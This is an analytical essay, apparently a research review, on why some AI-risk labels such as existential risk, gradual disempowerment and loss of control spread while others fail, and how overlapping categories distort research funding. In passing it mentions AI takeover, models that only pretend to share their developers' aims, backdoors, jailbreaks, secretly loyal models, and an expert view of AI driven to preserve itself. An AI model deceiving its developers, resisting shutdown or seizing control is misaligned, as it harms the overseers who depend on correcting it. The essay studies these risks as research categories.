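The model's emphasis on drama fits these cases less well. Gradual disempowerment reached 80,000 Hours within ten weeks despite being undramatic, while astronomical suffering has remained a small field even though the subject is highly dramatic. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the Center on Long-Term Risk deliberately limited its outreach. The model was also designed to explain public attention, whereas most of these labels have competed for support from a few hundred researchers and a handful of donors. In a community that small, one donor can add capacity, as happened when a Swiss nonprofit committed $15 million to cooperative AI.

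### Terms that different groups can share

A term can also spread because people with different aims can use it together. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) examines a zoology museum at Berkeley between 1907 and 1939. Its patron, Annie Alexander, was a keen amateur naturalist, and its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence about evolution and the environment. They needed amateur collectors, field hands and university administrators, who had their own reasons for taking part.

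Star and Griesemer argue that such groups can cooperate without consensus. They credit the museum's success to Grinnell's precise rules for collecting and recording specimens, which everyone could follow whatever they thought the specimens were for, and to what they call boundary objects, which the groups shared, such as a species or the terrain of California. A boundary object is "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" but keeps a common identity. People use it loosely when they work together and more precisely in their own work.

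Loss of control fits this description well. The International AI Safety Report, the EU and California define it differently, and each definition suits its users, but all three are recognisably about the same subject. Capability thresholds serve a similar purpose to Grinnell's rules, because a company and a regulator can both use them without agreeing on how likely a disaster is.

Gradual disempowerment may be turning into a boundary object too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of slow-moving accounts of existential risk, uses the term for a whole class of scenarios, including Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, which already had its own name. In *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, Collins cites work that predates the label, going back to a 1983 article on the ironies of automation.

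A term can be too loosely defined to spread, like "structural risk", or too specific, like "robust agent-agnostic process", which few people outside Critch's circle could use without first reading the post. But it is easy to decide after the fact that a successful term was loose to the right degree. "Value lock-in" covers both regimes that last a million years and chatbot users who repeat themselves. That breadth should make the term useful to many groups, yet no regulator has adopted it.

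### Five explanations and the cases against them

The two models describe how labels spread, but not what gives one label an advantage over another. The histories suggest five possible advantages. The scores below are rough, and another reader could reasonably score several differently.

| Label | Institution with steady money | Link to an established label | Clear research task | Few contested moral premises | Confirming events | Uptake |
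|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | Wide |
| Suffering risk | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Narrow |
| Value lock-in | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Moderate |
| Structural risk | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly | Narrow |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | Yes | Not at first | Partly | Partly | Fast, but recent |
| Extreme power concentration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Strong among funders, weak in law |
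| Loss of control | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Mostly afterwards | Wide in law |

Steady institutional funding seems to keep a label in use, but it doesn't make outsiders adopt it. The Future of Humanity Institute supported work on existential risk for 19 years, and Forethought has done something similar for power concentration. S-risk has had an institute since 2013, but few people outside its original community use the label. Gradual disempowerment spread faster without an institute.

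A link to an established label is an advantage, but it does not fully explain why some new labels spread and others did not. Kulveit and colleagues made such a link when they put existential risk at the front of their conference paper's title. Stable totalitarianism had one for much longer, but hardly anyone worked on it. Caplan's chapter on the subject appeared in the book that helped to launch the term "global catastrophic risk", and the EA Forum's entry on totalitarianism explains that a regime both global and stable could be an existential risk. S-risk is a second case against this explanation, since LessWrong's *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* calls s-risks an example of existential risk under Bostrom's original definition.

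A label may spread more easily when it gives researchers a clear task. Secret loyalties gave engineers something to build and test, and work on power concentration grew quickly afterwards. Clear tasks are probably the best explanation of what researchers choose to work on, but they can't explain the early success of gradual disempowerment, which had an 80,000 Hours profile before it had a list of concrete projects.

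Existential risk is hard to reconcile with the idea that labels spread more easily when they rest on few contested moral premises. Bostrom's premises about future people were disputed, yet the label still attracted tens of millions of dollars. Those premises may even have helped by persuading a few committed donors that this cause outranked the rest.

The philosophical premises became more of a handicap once the audience grew. The 2023 public warning mentioned extinction and left out the philosophy. Funders made similar changes. A comment on the EA Forum's *Existential risk* page lists several, including Open Philanthropy's renaming of its "Longtermism" community growth team to "GCR Capacity Building", after global catastrophic risk. Another fund replaced "Longtermism" with "Emerging Challenges". The commenter guessed that the motive was almost entirely public relations. Uncontroversial ethics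 are not enough to make a label spread, though. Hardly anyone objects to the ethics of structural risk, but the label still did not catch on.

Events that seem to confirm a risk can clearly matter. Public interest in global warming, for example, rose sharply after the heat and drought of 1988. But "loss of control" entered European and Californian rules before AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026, and the companies involved mostly used other words to describe those incidents. An event can also draw attention to the specific problem and away from the general label, as COVID-19 seems to have done with "existential risk" in 2020.

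None of the five explanations fits every case. The best explanation for which labels researchers and their funders take up is whether a label comes with a research task, and for legislators it is whether the morals behind the label are uncontroversial. It may be a mistake to look for one cause of spread in both groups.

### Labels that hardly anyone adopted

Enough people used each of the seven labels to leave a history, and even structural risk appeared in a company framework. A fair test of why some labels spread also needs to include labels that almost no one adopted.

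"Hyperexistential risk" contains the whole of an established label, "existential risk", but "s-risk", a shorter name for nearly the same thing, became more common. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed "ikigai risk", from the Japanese word for a reason to live, to describe a future in which people survive but lose their sense of purpose because AI does everything better. Few others use the term, although he modelled it on x-risk and s-risk and it is about as easy to understand as either.

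Critch and Krueger's 2020 report defined "prepotent AI" as AI whose deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and which humanity couldn't stop. The term is perhaps the most instructive failure, because it had three of the five advantages. The report offered research directions, tied the subject to existential safety, and didn't require readers to hold an unusual view about future generations. Krueger still used the term when he explained his motives on his Future of Life Institute profile page, but few others adopted it. Readers may have felt that "superintelligence" already covered most of what the term meant.

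Two more labels appear in EA Forum's *Topics in Need of Work*, a page of topic entries that need editing. "Value erosion" is a process in which competition favours countries, companies or AI systems with bad values until those values are locked in. The "fragile world hypothesis" holds that, if technology keeps developing forever, society will become so fragile that a shock big enough to destroy it is almost certain to arrive. "Value erosion" didn't catch on either, even though its entry credits Allan Dafoe, a prominent author who co-wrote the article on structural risk and directed a well-known research centre.

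These failures matter because a feature common among successful labels may be just as common among failed ones. Suppose 5 of 6 successful labels borrowed an established term, but so did 50 of 60 failed labels. Then 5 of the 55 labels with a borrowed term succeeded, as did 1 of the 11 without one. Both success rates are about 9%, so labels with a borrowed term were no more likely to succeed.

Nobody knows how many labels have failed, because failed labels are hard to find when few people mention them. The ones named here left more traces than most.

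### How little seven cases can prove

Five advantages, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways. Seven cases cover at most seven of these combinations, so nobody can hold four advantages fixed and vary the fifth. The closest thing to an experiment is the change of label from "stable totalitarianism" to "AI-enabled power grabs", but a new institution, a new research task and more capable AI came with it.

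Chance could also produce a convincing pattern. Suppose that four of the seven labels count as successes, and that some irrelevant feature also belongs to four of the seven. There are 35 ways to pick four labels out of seven, and in 13 of them at least three of the four are successes. The irrelevant feature would therefore look like a good explanation

13 ÷ 35 ≈ 37%

of the time. With five unrelated features of this kind, the chance that at least one looks good is about 90%.

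The cases aren't independent either. Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk", described an early version of gradual disempowerment and co-edited the book that contains Caplan's chapter on totalitarianism. Finnveden co-wrote the main technical paper on lock-in and the report on coups, and Krueger co-wrote the report on prepotent AI and the paper on gradual disempowerment. Open Philanthropy funded much of the early field, and under its new name it advises 80,000 Hours on the ranking. If a few dozen people changed their minds, several labels could gain or lose support at once.

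Even a plausible cause of a label's spread may instead be a result of it. Funders support subjects that already interest people, and researchers think up concrete tasks for problems they already take seriously. A better test would start with every label proposed in a given year, score each one before anyone knew whether it would spread, and check on all of them five years later.

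## Whether more categories sharpen or fragment research priorities

A new risk category can spread without helping anyone choose better research. Some people in AI safety welcome each new category because it may expose an overlooked danger. Others suspect that some categories are just different names for the same problem. Both sides have good arguments, but there is little direct evidence about how the categories themselves affect research priorities.

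### The case for more names

A separate name is most useful when a risk needs a different remedy from the ones people are already working on. AI-enabled power grabs are an example, because making an AI always obey its owner would prevent an AI takeover but would help the owner stage a coup. A funder who groups both dangers together as "AI risk" could pay for research on obedience and wrongly believe it reduces both.

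Broad terms can hide similar conflicts among technical researchers. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, separate three meanings of an "aligned" system: one that reliably does what its developers want, one that doesn't worsen harmful trends in society, and one that doesn't try to take over. Work towards one of these goals can set back another. Training a chatbot to make fewer false statements, for example, reduces misinformation but also makes the system more competent, which worries people who fear a takeover by very competent systems. Two applicants could both seek funding for "alignment" and have conflicting goals. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński therefore recommend more granular concepts.

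New category names can also attract new people. In their review of AI safety papers, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn that tying the whole field to existential risk may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and may lead people who doubt the existential danger to resist safety measures of any kind. A scholar of military coups with no opinion about superintelligence can contribute to work on power grabs, but might not respond to a call for research on existential risk.

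Finally, showing that a problem is neglected is hard until someone has defined it. Because extreme power concentration already had a definition, 80,000 Hours could estimate that only a few dozen people work on it.

### The case against

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) complain in *The AI risk repository* that people use one word for different problems and different words for the same problem, which makes it harder to coordinate a response. The history of AI risk labels supports their complaint. Official documents define "loss of control" in at least three ways, and researchers gave a slow loss of human influence at least six names between 2018 and 2024. Someone who searches for only one of those names will miss most of the earlier arguments and may spend months rediscovering an objection Christiano or Shulman raised years ago.

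Separate names can also make a shared cause harder to see. Competition between companies and countries appears in accounts of structural risk, multipolar failure, gradual disempowerment and loss of control. If each group studies one of these risks and treats competition as a given, nobody may work on competition itself.

Some of the groups are also very small. Thirty researchers who share a subject can review each other's work and train newcomers, but three groups of ten may struggle to do either, especially if they publish in different places.

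Bad categories are hard to get rid of, too. A researcher who coins a popular term gains citations and perhaps an organisation, whereas someone who shows that two terms mean the same thing probably gains much less. Events also seldom show whether a category is useful. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, point out that some of the dangers may appear only in the future, so people working on them get little useful feedback about their strategies. A category of future catastrophe can therefore survive for as long as people find it interesting, whereas doctors can drop a diagnosis that predicts nothing about their patients.

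### Counting one scenario three times

Suppose a funder thinks that loss of control, value lock-in and gradual disempowerment each have a 10% chance. These add up to 30%, but the sum is correct only if no scenario falls under more than one label. The earlier scenario, in which a government hands its courts and army to AI systems, falls under all three.

Suppose that scenarios of this shared kind have a probability of 8%, and that each label also covers a further 2% that belongs to it alone. Each label still has its 10%. But the chance that at least one of the three happens is

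8% + 2% + 2% + 2% = 14%,

which is less than half of the sum. The funder can't work this out from the three labels and their probabilities. If the labels covered exactly the same scenarios, the total would be 10%. If they were independent, it would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

Suppose the funder has $30 million and gives $10 million to each label. Each programme's manager spends in proportion to probability, putting $8 million into the shared scenarios and $2 million into the ones that only that label covers.

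| Scenarios | Probability | Money if the funder divides it by label | Money if the funder divides it by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by all three labels | 8% | $24m | $17.1m |
| Loss of control only | 2% | $2m | $4.3m |
| Value lock-in only | 2% | $2m | $4.3m |
| Gradual disempowerment only | 2% | $2m | $4.3m |
| Total | 14% | $30m | $30m |

When the money is divided by label, the shared scenarios get $3 million per percentage point of probability, and the rest get $1 million per point. The $24 million may also fund less research than it should, because three teams could unknowingly pay for the same work.

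Each manager might instead assume that the other two are covering the shared scenarios, and spend the full $10 million on the 2% that is clearly theirs. More than half of the danger would then get no money.

Labels can also distort comparisons with other causes. Suppose engineered pandemics have the same 14% chance as the three AI scenarios combined, but only one label. A funder who divided money equally among the four labels would give pandemics a quarter and the AI scenarios three quarters. Anyone who wanted more money for pandemics would have a reason to split them into "state bioweapons", "terrorist bioweapons" and "laboratory leaks".

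Real funders consider both probability and how much good an extra dollar would do, and a dollar can do more good where labels overlap. In this example, a remedy for the shared scenarios would reduce each label's risk from 10% to 2%. The funder could find this opportunity only by listing the scenarios under each label and checking for repeats. The arithmetic is therefore a strong argument against adding the labels' risks together, but a much weaker argument against having several labels.

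### How far the categories have multiplied

The fullest count of AI risks comes from the AI Risk Repository, a public database that MIT researchers compile from other people's lists. When it began in 2024, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) reported more than 700 risks from existing frameworks. Even the most thorough framework left out about 30% of them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that one revision in December 2025 added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories. By March 2026, Slattery and colleagues had 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

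The 1,725 entries can include the same danger many times, because the team extracts entries from each framework and links every one to its source. A danger that appears in twenty frameworks can have twenty entries. The total also grows when the team reads more documents, even if they contain no new risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* lists only 24 subdomains for sorting the entries by their effects, an average of about 72 entries per subdomain.

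Some of the labels that AI safety researchers use fit this scheme better than others. Extreme power concentration is close to "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", though that subdomain also covers ordinary inequality. Someone classifying gradual disempowerment would have to choose among power centralisation, the loss of human agency, and the "economic and cultural devaluation of human effort". Multipolar failure corresponds to "multi-agent risks". Existential risk, s-risk and value lock-in have no subdomains of their own, although "AI welfare and rights" covers part of the concern behind s-risk.

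These omissions make sense in a classification by type of harm, since many types of harm could lead to extinction or become permanent. But an official who used the 24 subdomains to set priorities would have nowhere to record whether a cyberattack was recoverable. Labels for severity and permanence are still useful alongside labels for causes, as long as nobody adds the two kinds together.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative also describes research on AI risks as fragmented, which makes it hard for decision-makers to see where action is most needed. To address this, it offers a common index that lets researchers keep their own terms and still find related work. This is more realistic than asking researchers to give up their labels, but the index works only if they use it. The repository also has two classification systems of its own, one by cause and one by domain, which add to the number of frameworks.

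### Researchers disagree about the scenarios

More categories would sharpen priorities if they helped researchers agree on which dangers matter most, but an early survey gives little sign that they do. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, wrote to 135 researchers, most of them at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. The survey asked them to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". The scenarios included deliberate misuse and a war that wouldn't have happened without AI.

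In the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, researchers as a group rated all the scenarios about equally likely, although individuals had strong opinions. Equal averages can come from either agreement or disagreement. Two scenarios average 50% each if ten researchers all give them 50%, but also if five researchers give the first 90% and the second 10% while the other five do the reverse. The survey results were closer to the second case.

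The survey also avoided double counting, because respondents had to divide a fixed total and Clarke and colleagues defined misuse to exclude any misuse during a war that AI had caused. Authors who publish separate estimates for separate labels don't have to follow either rule.

Both sides can use these results. If experts can't agree on the most likely disaster, it would be reckless to prepare for only one, and having several categories helps people remember the others. If researchers each work on the scenario they consider most likely, they will also spread across the scenarios without a central plan. On the other hand, people had discussed these scenarios for years, and naming them hadn't brought agreement.

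*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a report on interviews with people in the field, found no consensus on how AI might cause an existential disaster. Interviewees most often described a takeover by misaligned AI, but some rejected the assumptions behind that story. Others took a structural view and mentioned extreme inequality, the collapse of institutions and "gradual human disempowerment". The report appeared about eight months before the paper that turned almost the same phrase into a label.

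AI experts in general disagree even about whether to worry about catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and got 111 responses. The respondents fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that its users can control and switch off, while the other expected advanced AI to behave more like an agent, with a drive to preserve itself. Although 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% thought that people generally overstate them.

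Many respondents didn't know the existing vocabulary. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only its name. The same was true of 63% for "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek similar means, such as staying switched on. The difference between value lock-in and gradual disempowerment will mean very little to someone who has barely heard of alignment.

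Field found that the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with safety concepts, and concluded that communication should begin with clear foundations. The advice is sensible, but the correlation doesn't show that learning the terms makes people more worried, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. The sample is also small. The reported averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, rounded to two decimal places, which suggests that only seven of them responded.

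A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), shows that "AI risk" as a whole has an unclear boundary. Participants disagreed about how much of the world's catastrophic risk involves AI. Those who gave AI a large share found it hard to imagine a catastrophe without it, while those who gave it a smaller share considered the main alternatives substantial dangers in their own right. An engineered pandemic planned with a chatbot's help could count as an AI catastrophe, a biological one or both. Anyone who adds up published estimates for AI, pandemics and war may therefore count the same risk more than once, like the funder with three labels.

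### What the evidence on division measures

Two large studies examine whether researchers who work on different AI dangers have split into camps. Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics. Of these, 2,874 had only safety keywords, 2,959 had only ethics keywords, and 609 had both.

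They then mapped who had co-written papers, leaving out anyone with only one paper, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. The map has 1,233 authors who work purely on safety and 1,003 who work purely on ethics. If these authors chose co-authors at random from the combined group, about half of their collaborations would be within their own community.

A small number of papers connect the two communities. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of collaboration from safety researchers to ethics researchers and found that 5% of the papers, roughly 320, accounted for more than 85% of the links. When they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within one community rose to 85.8%, and when they removed the top 400, it rose to 90.7%. Contact between the fields could therefore shrink considerably if a few hundred people changed jobs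 or lost interest.

Another of their figures makes the divide look less severe. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields. An author could qualify with a single mixed paper, so the figure doesn't show that all of them work to connect the fields, but many researchers seem to have some interest in both.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) studied what AI ethics and AI safety papers say about each other's field. They collected 3,555 papers, split almost equally between the two fields, and included preprints from safety laboratories. They used a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to score the full text of each paper on how far it discussed the other field's positions and combined the two fields' ideas.

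By this measure, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged from the other field. The remaining 163 fell into three groups:

- 72 acknowledged the other field but kept their own agenda separate
- 59 tried to build connections while being open about disagreements
- 32 attacked the other field or tried to discredit it

The 95.4% figure shows that AI safety and AI ethics papers rarely discuss each other's field, but not that researchers refuse to do so. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, yet a paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field. An engineer who has found a faster way to test a model for hidden flaws has no obvious reason to mention AI ethics.

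The paper acknowledges that separation also has some advantages. Researchers can avoid divisive arguments and get on with their work, and independent groups may try ideas that a merged group would dismiss. But each field may rediscover what the other already knows, and both may neglect problems that fall between them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the fields already share several concerns, including transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

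Both studies measure the split between AI safety and AI ethics. The labels from existential risk to gradual disempowerment developed mostly on the safety side, so a paper on s-risks and a paper on power grabs would probably both count as safety work, even if their authors had never read each other's work. Neither study can therefore show whether these labels have divided safety researchers.

Mapping collaborations between people who publish under different labels could test this. For now, the only evidence is individual careers. Finnveden, Krueger and Lamerton, for example, have each worked under more than one label, which suggests that the barriers to moving are low. But they helped to establish the categories, and a newcomer whose fellowship, mentor and first job all belong to one label may find it harder to move.

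### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The best-known complaint about competing risks, which Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument, is that focusing on unlikely but enormous dangers takes talent, money and attention away from harms that AI is already causing, often to marginalised people. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven says that vague talk of extinction serves as a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems.

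Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this question in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then said how concerned they were about various AI risks.

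The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as discrimination or misinformation. If people had a fixed amount of concern to divide among risks, their worry about immediate harms should have fallen. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

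This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, which is about public concern. People can worry about two things at once, but money or research time spent on one project isn't available for another. Hoes and Gilardi didn't measure grants, research time or parliamentary business. Reading a few headlines is also very different from years of news coverage. And because the experiments compared extinction with present harms, they can't show whether one long-term label, such as loss of control, draws attention away from another, such as s-risk.

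A survey of AI researchers suggests that talk of extinction hasn't come to dominate their worries. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 of them, in over 90 countries, an open question about what worried them most. Responsible AI UK's article on the results is headlined *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. However, someone could consider extinction a serious possibility and still name something else as their biggest worry. The survey also doesn't show what these researchers work on, which may depend more on their funding than on their fears.

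### How funders divide the money

Foundations can divide their money by risk category, by research method, by the people or field that AI will affect, or by general community needs, such as training. The argument over labels matters most if they divide it by risk category, as some do. Longview Philanthropy's funding call on extreme power concentration, for example, names the risk it is meant to reduce.

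Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder in the field, mostly divides its AI money in other ways. In early 2025, it invited proposals for technical AI safety research and planned to spend roughly $40 million within five months, ten times the maximum size of the Future of Life Institute's programme on power concentration. The call's five groups covered 21 research areas, including attempts to "jailbreak" models (trick them into ignoring their safeguards), tests for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), and experiments on models that only pretend to share their developers' aims.

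These areas are methods and technical problems, and most could serve several risk categories. A better test for backdoors might catch an AI with aims of its own, a model secretly loyal to a company executive, or ordinary sabotage by a criminal, so an applicant could have proposed the test without choosing among these dangers. Defining areas this way also keeps the funder from paying for the same scenario three times under different names.

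Its governance call works in a similar way. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* lists six subject areas:

- technical tools for governance
- government policy
- the policies of leading AI companies
- international governance
- law
- strategic analysis, including research on how AI might cause a catastrophe

Applicants could ask for money for research, training programmes or an organisation's general costs. A first grant would typically be $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Every project had to relate to catastrophic risk from AI. The call gave malicious use and loss of control as examples, but applicants didn't have to choose a risk category.

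Broad risk categories matter more at the top of the organisation. The website menu above Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals*, an earlier version of the governance call, lists biosecurity and advanced AI separately under "Global Catastrophic Risks". It also has headings for forecasting and for building the field as a whole. So a category as large as "AI" can have its own staff and budget, but gradual disempowerment has to fit inside it. A grant that trains someone in AI policy may later help with work on any of the labelled risks, or on none of them.

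A more recent programme starts from the people AI will affect. Arizona State University's notice *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a $10–30 million Coefficient Giving call on global health and wellbeing as AI transforms the world. The call covers benefits as well as risks and pays particular attention to people in low- and middle-income countries.

Public research agendas can follow the same pattern. The contents page of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists ways of assessing risk first, then ways of specifying, building and checking trustworthy systems. Loss of control has its own entry, but as one of several kinds of risk assessment.

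If funders allocate most money by research method, new risk labels probably matter less than either side assumes. A new label doesn't automatically bring money to a neglected problem or take it from older categories, since those don't have fixed budgets. The evidence for this allocation comes mainly from one funder, though a very large one, and it fits Silva's finding that interpretability, a method, is the largest single topic in AI safety papers.

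Dividing money by method can also neglect some risks, because a list of methods chosen for misaligned language models will favour the risks those methods can address. A test for backdoors fits easily in the technical call, but a study of why governments might stop serving citizens whose taxes they no longer need would have to compete under strategic analysis or policy in the governance call. A funder could therefore neglect gradual disempowerment without ever deciding that it was unimportant.

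Funding research by method can also move double counting from probability estimates to financial accounts. If three charities each count the same $1 million interpretability grant towards a different risk category, their reports will show a combined $3 million of work.

Labels can still influence which gaps funders notice. The governance call closed in January 2026, and Coefficient Giving said its staff would spend more time finding and filling critical gaps themselves. In the discussion of the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, from a meeting that year, one participant said that disagreements over how the community allocates its resources had partly prompted the survey. The participant added that memos calling for more emphasis on "risks from aligned AI" had received many upvotes. These risks, such as a power grab or gradual disempowerment, would remain even if AI systems did what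 their operators wanted. Someone who wants a funder to treat one of them as a gap has to explain what it includes and what existing grants already cover, and a well-defined label makes both easier.
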